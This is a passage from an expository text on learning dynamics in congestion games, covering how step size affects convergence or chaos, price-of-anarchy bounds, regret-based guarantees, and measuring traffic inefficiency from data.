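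Small step sizes avoid the problem. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) proves that, in potential games, average regret vanishes for suitable versions of mirror descent, a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights, even if the step size stays constant. It also notes that variants of these rules can be chaotic when the step size is large.

The dispute is about which step sizes are realistic. If N units of traffic respond to absolute delays with a learning rate ε, the effective step size a is approximately ε · N^d. At degree 4, doubling the traffic multiplies a by 16, so the learning rate must fall by the same factor to keep the even split stable. Piliouras and colleagues argue that drivers have no way to coordinate such an adjustment. However, it is also a strong assumption that 99 per cent of drivers change roads every day. Drivers who notice the pattern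 could halve their delays by staying where they are.

The factor 2^d arises in a regular two-day cycle, although the paper's abstract also describes the setting as chaotic. The proof of chaos for gradient descent uses another example, in which the two roads have different cost functions. The first road has a constant cost of 2/3. The second has a cost of 2x/3 up to a load of x = 0.7, and its cost rises much more steeply after that. With a step size of 1, the share of traffic on the second road can cycle through 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, this three-day cycle implies that the same rule also has cycles of every other length and infinitely many starting points from which play never becomes periodic. The average cost over the three-day cycle is 1.68 times the optimum, compared with 1.33 times at the equilibrium.

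### Guarantees and forecasts

The upper bound of 5/2 holds even if the worst equilibria are unstable. It covers every equilibrium of every affine game, including those that players do reach, and applying it requires no knowledge of where play starts or how players learn. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues defend a version that assumes only that players have low regret in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (2008). Efficient algorithms can achieve low regret even in many games where a player has exponentially many actions.

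This defence works for a planner who wants to rule out severe inefficiency. It does not show that players will reach the worst case, and it applies only when they have low regret, which the two-day cycle shows is not guaranteed. Players can also have high regret and still keep the total cost within the bound. Suppose four players choose between two identical resources, each of which costs every user x when x players use it, and all pick the same one. Their total cost is 16, which is twice the optimum and within the bound of 5/2. Yet each pays 4, although any of them could secure an expected cost of 2.5 by tossing a coin, whatever the others do. Piliouras and colleagues use games of this kind to show that a cost below the bound is no evidence that players behave sensibly.

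Forecasting a particular network's inefficiency requires its cost functions, its demand and a tested model of how users adapt. Data can also improve the guarantee. If a planner can estimate what users would lose by switching to their routes in the optimum, the stability margin gives a bound for that network. Benita and colleagues similarly used data from Singapore to justify excluding networks in which people take very indirect routes.

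However, traffic counts averaged over many days can be misleading. In the two-day cycle, each road carries half of the traffic on average, which is the optimal split, even though the actual cost could be fifteen times the optimum. Measuring the ratio therefore requires travel times and loads from the same day, because total cost depends on how many users experience each delay.
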